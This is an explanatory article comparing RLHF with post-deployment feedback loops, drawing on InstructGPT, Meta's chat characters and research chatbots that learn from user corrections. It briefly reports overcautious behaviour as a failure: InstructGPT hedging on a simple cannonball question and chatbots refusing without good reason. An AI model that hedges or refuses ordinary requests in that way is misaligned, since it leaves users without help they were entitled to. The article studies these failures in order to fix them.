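# RLHF and post-deployment feedback loops: two ways human judgement improves a language model

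## RLHF and deployment feedback loops: definitions and differences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model then trains to write answers that the second one scores highly. A deployment feedback loop is a process that a developer runs for a model already in use. Staff gather cases in which the model answered wrongly, unhelpfully or harmfully, work out the cause, and use the cases to test and improve later versions. People often confuse the two, and they do overlap. A loop can end in a round of RLHF, and RLHF can take its prompts from real conversations.

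### How developers make a chat model

Chat models start out as text predictors. During pre-training, a developer feeds a neural network a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with pre-training only, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

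That further training is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence behind ChatGPT. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers written by humans or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a model of human preference, a rule, or a test such as checking the result of a sum. Lambert explains that fine-tuning on examples works word by word towards one given text, while reinforcement learning works on whole answers and also shows the model which kinds to avoid.

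When post-training ends, the developer freezes the weights and gives the result a name. This frozen copy is a model version, or snapshot. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing Claude model ID; it releases updates under new IDs. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* explains that this lets outside developers rely on stable performance. A product name, however, can cover several versions. In the first year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates under that name, each with new post-training.

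Most deployed models do not change their weights while people use them. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because the application feeds the earlier messages back in as input at every turn, and a memory feature adds saved notes to that input. Changing the weights takes a separate training run, which uses a lot of computing power. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one round of reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta occupied 256 high-end GPUs for one to two days. A developer who tests a version before release also wants the public to get the version that passed, and weights that changed with every conversation would quickly make the test results out of date. Some developers still retrain often. Cursor, for example, retrains its coding model Composer on user behaviour every few hours.

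### What RLHF is

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The model writes two or more answers to each of a set of prompts, and people compare the answers and mark which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. Because the reward model's scores are used in place of new human judgements, a limited number of comparisons can guide training on far more answers.

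According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and a typical contract with a data supplier might run for six weeks, with a batch of comparisons every week. Developers prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model in training or a closely related model, because a reward model trained only on another model's answers judges this model's answers less reliably. AI judges, which are language models that label or score another model's answers, now produce some of this data, though the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset.

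### The stages of a deployment feedback loop

A loop has no standard recipe, and developers name and divide its parts differently. The following eight stages cover most of what they do.

1. Collect. The developer logs production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users bring, along with any user signals. A thumbs-down is an explicit signal. A repeated question or a heavy edit is an implicit one.
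2. Select. Nobody can read everything, so filters, AI judges or staff pick out conversations that probably went wrong. A record of one that did is a failure example.
3. Diagnose. Someone works out why the model failed, and whether the fault lies in the model at all.
4. Write a test. The failure example and variants of it go into an evaluation set, a fixed collection of prompts with a scoring method, so that the developer can compare versions on it.
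5. Repair. The developer changes whatever the diagnosis points to.
6. Check for regressions, behaviours that are worse in the new version than in the old.
7. Release the new version, often to a small share of users first.
8. Monitor the traffic, which starts the next round of collection.

NVIDIA ran a loop of this kind on NVInfo, an internal assistant for more than 30,000 employees. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) collected 495 answers that employees had marked thumbs-down over three months and looked for faults they could trace to a particular component. In 26 cases, the router had sent the question to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has went to the one for public holidays instead of the one for company policy. Extrapolating from about half the sample, the team estimated that another 3.2%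 of the answers failed because the system reworded the question badly before searching. It then fine-tuned a small model for each task. The new router reached 96% accuracy at a tenth of the old one's size. Rewording accuracy rose by 3.7%, measured on synthetic questions that the team had generated from the failures it had analysed by hand. The two faults together account for about one thumbs-down in twelve, so the fixes did not address most of the complaints.

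Diagnosis is the stage developers are most tempted to skip, by training on everything users disliked. Users often cannot diagnose a failure themselves; Shukla and colleagues found that their comments sometimes miss the cause of a bad answer. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system of the same name that repairs small deployed models. Before retraining, the system groups failures into categories, labels each as fixable by training or external to the model, and probes the live model to confirm that a weakness is systematic and not a one-off error. A simpler method that retrained on all the data got sharply worse as soon as the data became noisy.

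The repair need not change the model's weights. A developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before every conversation, in an afternoon. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the company periodically updates the prompt in its Claude apps to improve responses, and that these updates do not reach developers who use the model through its programming interface. The same weights can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the interface. A developer can also add a filter, rewrite the policy that labellers and reviewers follow, write new example answers for fine-tuning, or use RLHF by commissioning new comparisons for the reward model.

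| | RLHF | Deployment feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A training method | A process that a developer repeats |
| What it records | Comparisons between answers sampled from the model | Failure examples from real use |
| Who judges | Usually hired labellers with written guidelines | Users first, by rating, complaining or editing; then reviewers or an AI judge |
| Source of the prompts | A set that the developer chooses for training | Whatever users bring |
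| What changes | The model's weights | Any of several things: a test, example answers, reward data, the system prompt, a filter, a written policy |
| Sign of success | People prefer the new answers | The failure stops appearing, in the test and in the traffic |

The entries describe the usual case. Hired labellers turn up inside loops, and RLHF prompts can come from production traffic.

### One wrong dose, followed down both paths

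A fictional example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A parent asks a chatbot how many millilitres of a fever syrup to give a child who needs 150 mg, but does not mention the syrup's strength. The syrup contains 30 mg per millilitre, so the right answer is 5 ml. The model assumes 10 mg per millilitre and confidently answers "15 ml", which is three times the correct dose.

In a deployment feedback loop, the first difficulty is detecting this failure, because the parent believes the answer and may even press thumbs-up. The developer learns of it only if the parent later writes that the pharmacist said 5 ml, or if an AI judge that scans medical conversations flags the answer for a reviewer who knows about doses. If either happens, the reviewer tries similar questions and finds that the model calculates correctly when the question states the strength but guesses when it doesn't,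 so more training on arithmetic would be wasted. The team then writes a test of dose questions, half of which state the strength. When the strength is missing, an answer passes if it asks for the strength or sends the parent to the label. When the strength is given, an answer passes only if it gives the right number, which guards against a model that has learned to avoid every question about medicine.

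The quickest fix is a line in the system prompt telling the model never to assume a medicine's strength. For the next version, the team adds example answers, or comparisons that favor responses in which the model asks for the strength instead of guessing. The team then reruns the dose test and the older tests, releases the version, and watches whether parents still come back with corrections from the pharmacist.

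RLHF on its own starts from a set of training prompts, not from this parent, and those prompts may or may not include a question about a child's dose. If they do, the model writes two answers. Perhaps both give 15 ml, but only one adds advice to read the label and ring a pharmacist when in doubt. The labeller rightly prefers that answer, although its dose is still wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison need only be better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be incorrect. From this pair, the reward model can learn that caution scores well in medical answers. That lesson is useful and may carry over to thousands of medical questions that no one has written a test for, but the next version of the model could still answer 15 ml, only with more cautious wording.

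The result could also be better. If one of the sampled answers includes a request for the strength, and the labeller sees why that matters, the comparison will train the model to ask for it. The outcome depends on what the model happens to write and what the labeller happens to know. RLHF doesn't include a step for rechecking this question after training, so a developer who wants one has to add it.

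### Two common errors

Developers have repeated RLHF from early on, though people often describe it as finished before a model's public release. The three-step diagrams of RLHF encourage that description because they end with a finished model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's early account of its assistant, describes an "iterated online" form that trains a new model at each iteration. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that iterations happened about once a week, both in that work and for Meta's Llama 2. The new models went to crowdworkers, so these examples don't show RLHF continuing after a public release.

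Meta combined RLHF with a deployment feedback loop to improve its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model, seven before the public rollout on July 29, 2024 and eight after it. After the launch, the team sampled real conversations and had trained annotators rank alternative replies, rewrite poor ones and mark known failures, such as refusals without good reason. The team trained the main reward model on the annotators' preferences, and put each new chat model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before deployment. RLHF was therefore part of the deployment feedback loop, which makes the two hard to separate. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) had already observed that retraining reward models on user data adds a second feedback loop around the one inside the training run.

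Pressing thumbs-down creates a record rather than retraining the model. In the Playground, a page where developers try out OpenAI's models, clicking the button gives the user the option of sending the conversation so far to OpenAI's feedback systems. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a rating makes the entire conversation available for possible training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that, for its commercial products, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID, and may use it for analysis, research or training. Both policies allow training on a rated conversation but don't promise it. Somebody still has to select the record, decide what it is evidence of, and include it in a training run for a later version,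 and most records probably never get that far.

Developers can also use ratings to evaluate a model without training on them. Before launch, OpenAI tries a candidate version on a small group of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. OpenAI has also trained on ratings directly, using them as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Even then, it used the ratings in bulk to train the next version, without changing the one users had just rated.

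### Three questions that classify any case

Published accounts use "feedback", "flywheel", "alignment" and "RLHF" freely, and the label on a system is a poor guide to what it does. Three questions sort most cases out:

- What did the developer record?
- Who judged it?
- What did the developer change?

NVInfo used a deployment feedback loop without RLHF. NVIDIA recorded employees' thumbs-downs on answers, its team judged the causes, and each of two components got a fine-tuned model. For its characters, Meta recorded real conversations and comparisons of replies to them. Trained annotators did most of the judging, and reinforcement learning changed the weights, so both terms apply.

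The system that Han and colleagues built for the Meta AI chatbot is harder to classify. They recorded whether a user had put a heart emoji on an answer, trained a reward model to predict hearts, and used it in reinforcement learning together with two reward models trained on annotators' preferences. Learning from hearts resembles RLHF, except that a heart is a reaction to one answer rather than a choice between two. Han and colleagues treat it as a separate method and call it reinforcement learning from user feedback. Other writers use the term RLHF more broadly. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) applies it to a recommender system that learns from engagement patterns and shifts in sentiment, and Lambert remarks that in everyday speech RLHF has come to cover several overlapping approaches. The broad usage fits the literal meaning of the term, since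 a heart from a user is human feedback.

From here on, RLHF means only reinforcement learning against a reward learned from human comparisons of a model's answers, whoever makes those comparisons. If a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and the developer trains a reward model on the choice, that is RLHF. Training on hearts, thumbs or edits is reinforcement learning on user signals. These signals carry different information from comparisons, because a comparison holds the question fixed and varies only the answer, while a reaction also depends on the topic and the mood. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, that the hearts clustered in areas such as personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and that users often gave them as a way of saying goodbye. Their heart-predicting model also sometimes penalized appropriate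 refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request.

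## InstructGPT: RLHF step by step

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by applying RLHF to GPT-3, its text predictor from 2020. Most three-step diagrams of RLHF are based on it. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. Leading developers have since extended this recipe, but it is still the easiest one to study, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes almost all of it, including the labellers' instructions and nationalities. The developers of the most complex later models have released much less.

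RLHF predates InstructGPT. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people choose between samples of their behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used the same idea for summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers typed.

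GPT-3 was bad at following instructions. When the researchers asked its largest version, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments, none of them about a frog, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, but they did not pick among the answers. They trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

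### The labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a score of about 6 out of 7 for the replies. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. Of the 19 labellers who answered a later survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

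The test therefore favoured people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Even so, two labellers agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

### Demonstrations

Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the team had no stock of realistic prompts. Labellers invented arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions followed by several solved examples, and wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when joining the waiting list for OpenAI's API. They then wrote the answers. The final set of demonstrations had about 13,000 training prompts, 11,295 from labellers and 1,430 from customers.

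GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers by supervised fine-tuning. Training usually stops when a model no longer gets better at predicting demonstrations it has not seen, which happened here after one pass through the data. The researchers made 16 passes because people's ratings of the answers kept improving. Success at predicting the next word of a good answer is evidently an imperfect guide to what people like, which is a reason to collect judgements of whole answers as well. The copies of the model that went on to reinforcement learning were trained for only two passes, with some pre-training text mixed in.

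### Rankings and the reward model

For each of about 33,000 further prompts, labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers sampled from OpenAI's models, mostly the supervised ones. Ranking $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so 4 answers give 6 and 9 answers give 36. The whole set therefore gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the team dropped.

Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of 9 appears in 8 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the particular answers it had seen and getting worse at judging new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

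The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with its last layer replaced, so that it returned one number instead of a prediction of the next word. (Versions with 175 billion parameters trained less stably.) Training minimised this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score a reward model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. $E$ is an average over the dataset $D$ of comparisons. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, which stops a ranking of 9 answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of 4.

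The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. When the gap is 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores more strongly towards the labeller's order.

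This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Statisticians call the link between gaps and probabilities the Bradley–Terry model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that it assumes each answer has a hidden value and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. If 73% of labellers prefer a short answer and 27% firmly prefer a long one, the model therefore learns the same gap as if all of them had been slightly unsure. OpenAI could rarely have distinguished these cases in its data, because it sent most comparisons to a single labeller to save money. The reward models did generalise fairly well to other people, predicting 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings they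 had trained on and 69.6% of those made by labellers left out of training.

### Reinforcement learning

In the last step, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and the reward model scored them. No person looked at these answers. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights in small steps. Each model went through 256,000 rounds of one prompt and one answer, so it met every prompt about eight times. Training maximised this objective:

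$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{RL}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi^{RL}(x)\big]$$

The first term is the reward model's score. If training used only this term, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing like them.

The term with $\beta$ penalizes that drift. $\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the supervised model it started from. When an answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm of their ratio is positive and the reward falls. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each is now 1.65 times as likely as before. The logarithm of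 1.65 is about 0.5, so the total is about 50, and the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.02 × 50 = 1 point. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is usually called the "KL penalty". People rated the answers poorly when $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02.

The term with $\gamma$ gives the model credit for still predicting ordinary pre-training text well, regardless of how it answers customers. The team added it after early runs had damaged the model's other abilities.

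All this was cheap next to pre-training. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing for its reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

### What people preferred, and what got worse

To test the models, labellers judged answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning only. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to this baseline more often than they preferred the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to it. When they compared the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models directly, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples of how to follow instructions.

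The labellers who supplied the training data also judged the results, so their judgements might have favoured InstructGPT. The team therefore hired a separate group from the same suppliers, without giving them the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers did. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

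So the preference looks real, but it doesn't mean the small model was more capable than the large one. The small model had become much better at doing what people asked with the limited ability it had. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. The small model was also slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

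Other results are consistent with that interpretation. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when instructed to be offensive, they were much more toxic than GPT-3. Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when they made the training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation.

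RLHF also caused regressions on public benchmarks. The table gives scores for the largest models, tested without examples in the prompt. Higher is better, and the last column shows the model that Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF without pre-training text | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
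| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pre-training text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its normal value, to hold the model closer to the original, was not enough to recover these losses. The DROP score hardly recovered, but reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause, because the supervised model also scored low. With a few solved examples in the prompt, InstructGPT reached 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3, so some of the lost points may reflect the form of its answers more than a lost ability to read.

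### Prompts from customers, judgements from labellers

InstructGPT's training depended on a deployed model. OpenAI had released a supervised version in early 2021, and most of the later prompts came from customers who tried it in the Playground. OpenAI alerted them that it could use their prompts to train future models. The team excluded prompts from customers' production applications because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. Customers supplied 11% of the demonstration prompts, 80% of the ranking prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts.

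The training data included customers' prompts but did not record whether a customer had liked the earlier model's answer, or had rephrased the question and tried again. A labeller instead guessed what each prompt was for and ranked new answers to it. The labeller could not see where the answer would be used, and so might not know whether a summary was meant for a lawyer or a child.

OpenAI removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each customer to about 200 and filtered out personal details. None of these steps depended on how the earlier model had answered, so OpenAI was not choosing prompts because something had gone wrong. On the three questions that classify a case, OpenAI recorded demonstrations and rankings of sampled answers, hired labellers provided the judgement, and training changed the weights. InstructGPT is therefore an example of RLHF that used prompts from deployment, but not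 of a deployment feedback loop.

One of the mistakes InstructGPT still made shows what the missing stages could have added. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened partly because few training prompts contained a false premise. Sampling more prompts in the same way would have added few with false premises, but a team that started from the sock answer would look for similar mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a similar approach, in which labellers deliberately look for a model's mistakes.

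InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that the cause was their instructions, which had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The reward model had probably learned this preference and applied it too widely. Adding more questions like this one would not help much if labellers kept ranking the answers by the same rule, so the fix would have to start with the instructions.

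It is hard to tell how much the customers' prompts contributed. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and each version won fewer than a third of its comparisons with the supervised model. Public collections lean towards classification and short questions, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. But labellers had written almost 90% of the supervised model's prompts, some based on waiting-list applications, so knowing roughly what customers wanted may have been enough to outperform the public collections.

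Customers' prompts influenced which tasks the model was trained on. These customers were an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

### Post-training by 2026

The formulas have lasted better than the rest of the recipe. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* still presents the pairwise loss and the KL-penalised objective as the standard way to learn from preferences. But in the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a multi-round post-training process, and credits it mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Some methods drop the reward model. Direct preference optimization, from 2023, for example, adjusts the chat model's weights directly from the preference pairs.

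Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, illustrates the change in scale. It used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, mostly written by other language models such as GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI had used 13,000 prompts with answers from people. The recipe then used about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. In this last stage, a program checks each answer instead of a reward model scoring it, so a confident tone doesn't raise the reward. The method only works for tasks whose answers a program can check.

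DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built the training of its reasoning model R1 around such checks. According to Lambert, R1's training began with more than 100,000 worked solutions from an earlier model, followed by a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The developers then kept the better answers from that stage, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and used reward models for general preferences only in a final round, alongside more checkable problems. OpenAI's 2025 account of ChatGPT's training also describes combining several reward signals in one run. Reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5% as much computing as pre-training its base model, and that share has since been growing at the leading laboratories.

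Many requests have no single right answer that a program can check. For these requests, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. For the parent's question about fever syrup, one criterion might be that the model asks how strong the syrup is. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether models with only 1.7 billion parameters can act as the judge. The judge reads a question, an answer and a criterion, and predicts whether the answer meets the criterion. In one version, the researchers first train the small model on GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts. They also score the judges against GPT-4o's verdicts, so a judge that copies one of GPT-4o's mistakes is marked correct. Rewards from such a judge can replace those from the reward model in the objective above, with the rest of the training unchanged. But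 no person compares two answers at any point, so this is no longer RLHF.

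## Chatbots that learn from users' corrections

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it kept its customers' prompts but did not record what they thought of the answers. Another line of research, much of it from Facebook's (later Meta's) AI laboratory, trains chatbots on users' reactions. The chatbot stores what people say it got wrong, and its developers retrain it on that record. Reactions are easy to collect, but it is hard to work out which ones a model should learn from.

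### The self-feeding chatbot

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built the "self-feeding chatbot", a chatbot for small talk that gathered its own training examples while people used it. It was tiny by today's standards and chose each reply from about 128,000 sentences that people had written in earlier conversations. It ranked these sentences based only on its own last message and the user's answer, then sent the one with the highest score.

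The researchers first trained the chatbot on PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations between crowdworkers who were asked to get to know each other. Each training example pairs the conversation so far with what a person said next.

Crowdworkers chatted with an early version of the chatbot and rated each reply from 1 to 5. To detect failures, a separate network learned to tell replies rated 1 from those rated 3 or more, using only 1,000 examples. This classifier also reads the user's next message, which makes the job much easier, since "What are you talking about?" signals a failure whatever the topic. Rules that flag a mistake whenever the chatbot is unsure what to say did badly, because a chatbot can be unsure which of two good replies to give and confident about a terrible one. On F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, the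 classifier reached 0.84 and the best uncertainty rule 0.56.

After every user message, the classifier estimates the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1:

- At 0.5 or above, the system stores the user's message as an example of what a person would say at that point, and the conversation goes on.
- Below 0.5, the chatbot apologises and asks what it should have said instead. The system stores the user's answer with the conversation up to, but not including, the bad reply. The chatbot then asks for a new topic.

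In one recorded conversation, a user asked the chatbot about the last mistake it had made, and it replied that it had a toothpick business. The user objected. When the chatbot asked what would have been better, the user answered "told me about a recent mistake".

That answer is an instruction, so the chatbot could not use it as a reply. In a sample of 200 such answers, only 53% would have worked word for word. The researchers kept them all uncleaned and trained the network simultaneously to choose the next message in a normal conversation and to predict the feedback a user was about to give. The second task helps with the first because both depend on working out what the user wanted. The researchers periodically retrained the chatbot on everything collected so far.

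The table shows how often the chatbot picked the real human reply from 20 candidates, depending on how many PersonaChat examples it started with.

| Training data | 20,000 PersonaChat examples | 131,000 PersonaChat examples |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| With 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| With 60,000 pieces of feedback | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| With both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

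With the small starting set, the 120,000 examples from deployment helped about as much as 40,000 more PersonaChat examples would have. With the large one, they added only 1.6 points. The chatbot gained about as much from 20,000 pieces of feedback as from 60,000 ordinary messages from satisfied users. These figures measure how well the chatbot predicts human small talk, not whether people like talking to it. The "users" were also paid crowdworkers in a simulated deployment.

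The researchers also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, keeping only those that seemed to satisfy the user. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Good replies were hard to identify automatically, whereas complaints mostly resembled one another.

### Fresh and stale feedback

After retraining, a model may no longer make the mistakes in its old failure examples, and it may make new ones. Hancock and colleagues therefore tested whether it helps to collect new feedback after retraining. They collected 40,000 pieces of feedback on the first version of their chatbot, retrained it on 20,000 of them, and had crowdworkers talk to the new version to collect another 20,000. They then compared two chatbots, each trained on the same 20,000 PersonaChat examples and 40,000 pieces of feedback. The one whose feedback was all about the first version scored 36.7%, and the one with 20,000 pieces about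 each version scored 37.1%.

The 0.4-point difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.027). Using 40,000 extra PersonaChat examples instead of the feedback would have raised the score to 39.1%. The fresh feedback changed a third of the training data and closed about a sixth of the gap to 39.1%.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with messages from satisfied users, freshness made no difference (35.4% with old messages, 35.3% with a mixture). This supports their explanation, because a correction points to something the current version gets wrong, while an ordinary message would be much the same whichever version the user was talking to.

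The result suggests that examples of failures are most useful for repairing the version that produced them. Developers prefer on-policy data in RLHF for a similar reason. But the evidence comes from one retraining of one small chatbot, and older feedback was still useful, since feedback about the first version alone had already raised accuracy from 30.3% to 36.7%. Hancock and colleagues suggested retraining after every 5,000 pieces of feedback instead of every 20,000, but left testing this for later work.

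### Asking which part failed

The self-feeding chatbot collects its failures and trains on them, but nobody diagnoses what went wrong. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had users diagnose the failures of two Meta chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Both have about 3 billion parameters and search the internet before replying. A bad reply can come from a bad search query, poor use of good results, or a mistake in writing the reply itself.

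The researchers asked crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot with internet access, and collected 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. Crowdworkers then worked through the tasks with the chatbots and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. When a reply was unsatisfactory, they described the fault in their own words, chose which step had failed, and supplied a correction, which could be a better query, the relevant passage from the search results, or a better reply. The chatbot continued from the corrected version so that one mistake didn't ruin the rest of the conversation. The resulting dataset, FITS, has more than 210,000 messages.

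Since the same conversations contained every kind of feedback, the researchers could compare what each was worth:

- Corrected replies served as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
- Component corrections trained the part at fault, so that a user's better query taught the chatbot to write queries.
- For free-text comments, they reused the self-feeding chatbot's method of predicting what the user will write.
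- Votes of good or bad trained a reward model. In "reranking", the chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. In another method, the chatbot trains on its own highest-scoring drafts.
- DIRECTOR, a modified language model, also learns from votes. It has a second output that estimates, for each possible next word, whether that word suits a good reply, and it combines this estimate with the usual prediction as it writes.

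These methods are not RLHF, because none of them used reinforcement learning. The reward model only selected finished drafts, either to send to the user or to use as examples for the chatbot to imitate. The table gives the share of replies that crowdworkers rated as good in new conversations.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
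| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Votes, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Votes, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Component corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Component corrections and votes, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

For both chatbots, training the component at fault worked better than training on corrected replies alone. Training on votes worked surprisingly well given how little effort voting takes, and for SeeKeR it worked better than training on corrected replies. This matters for deployed chatbots because Xu and colleagues expected that requests for detailed feedback might put ordinary users off.

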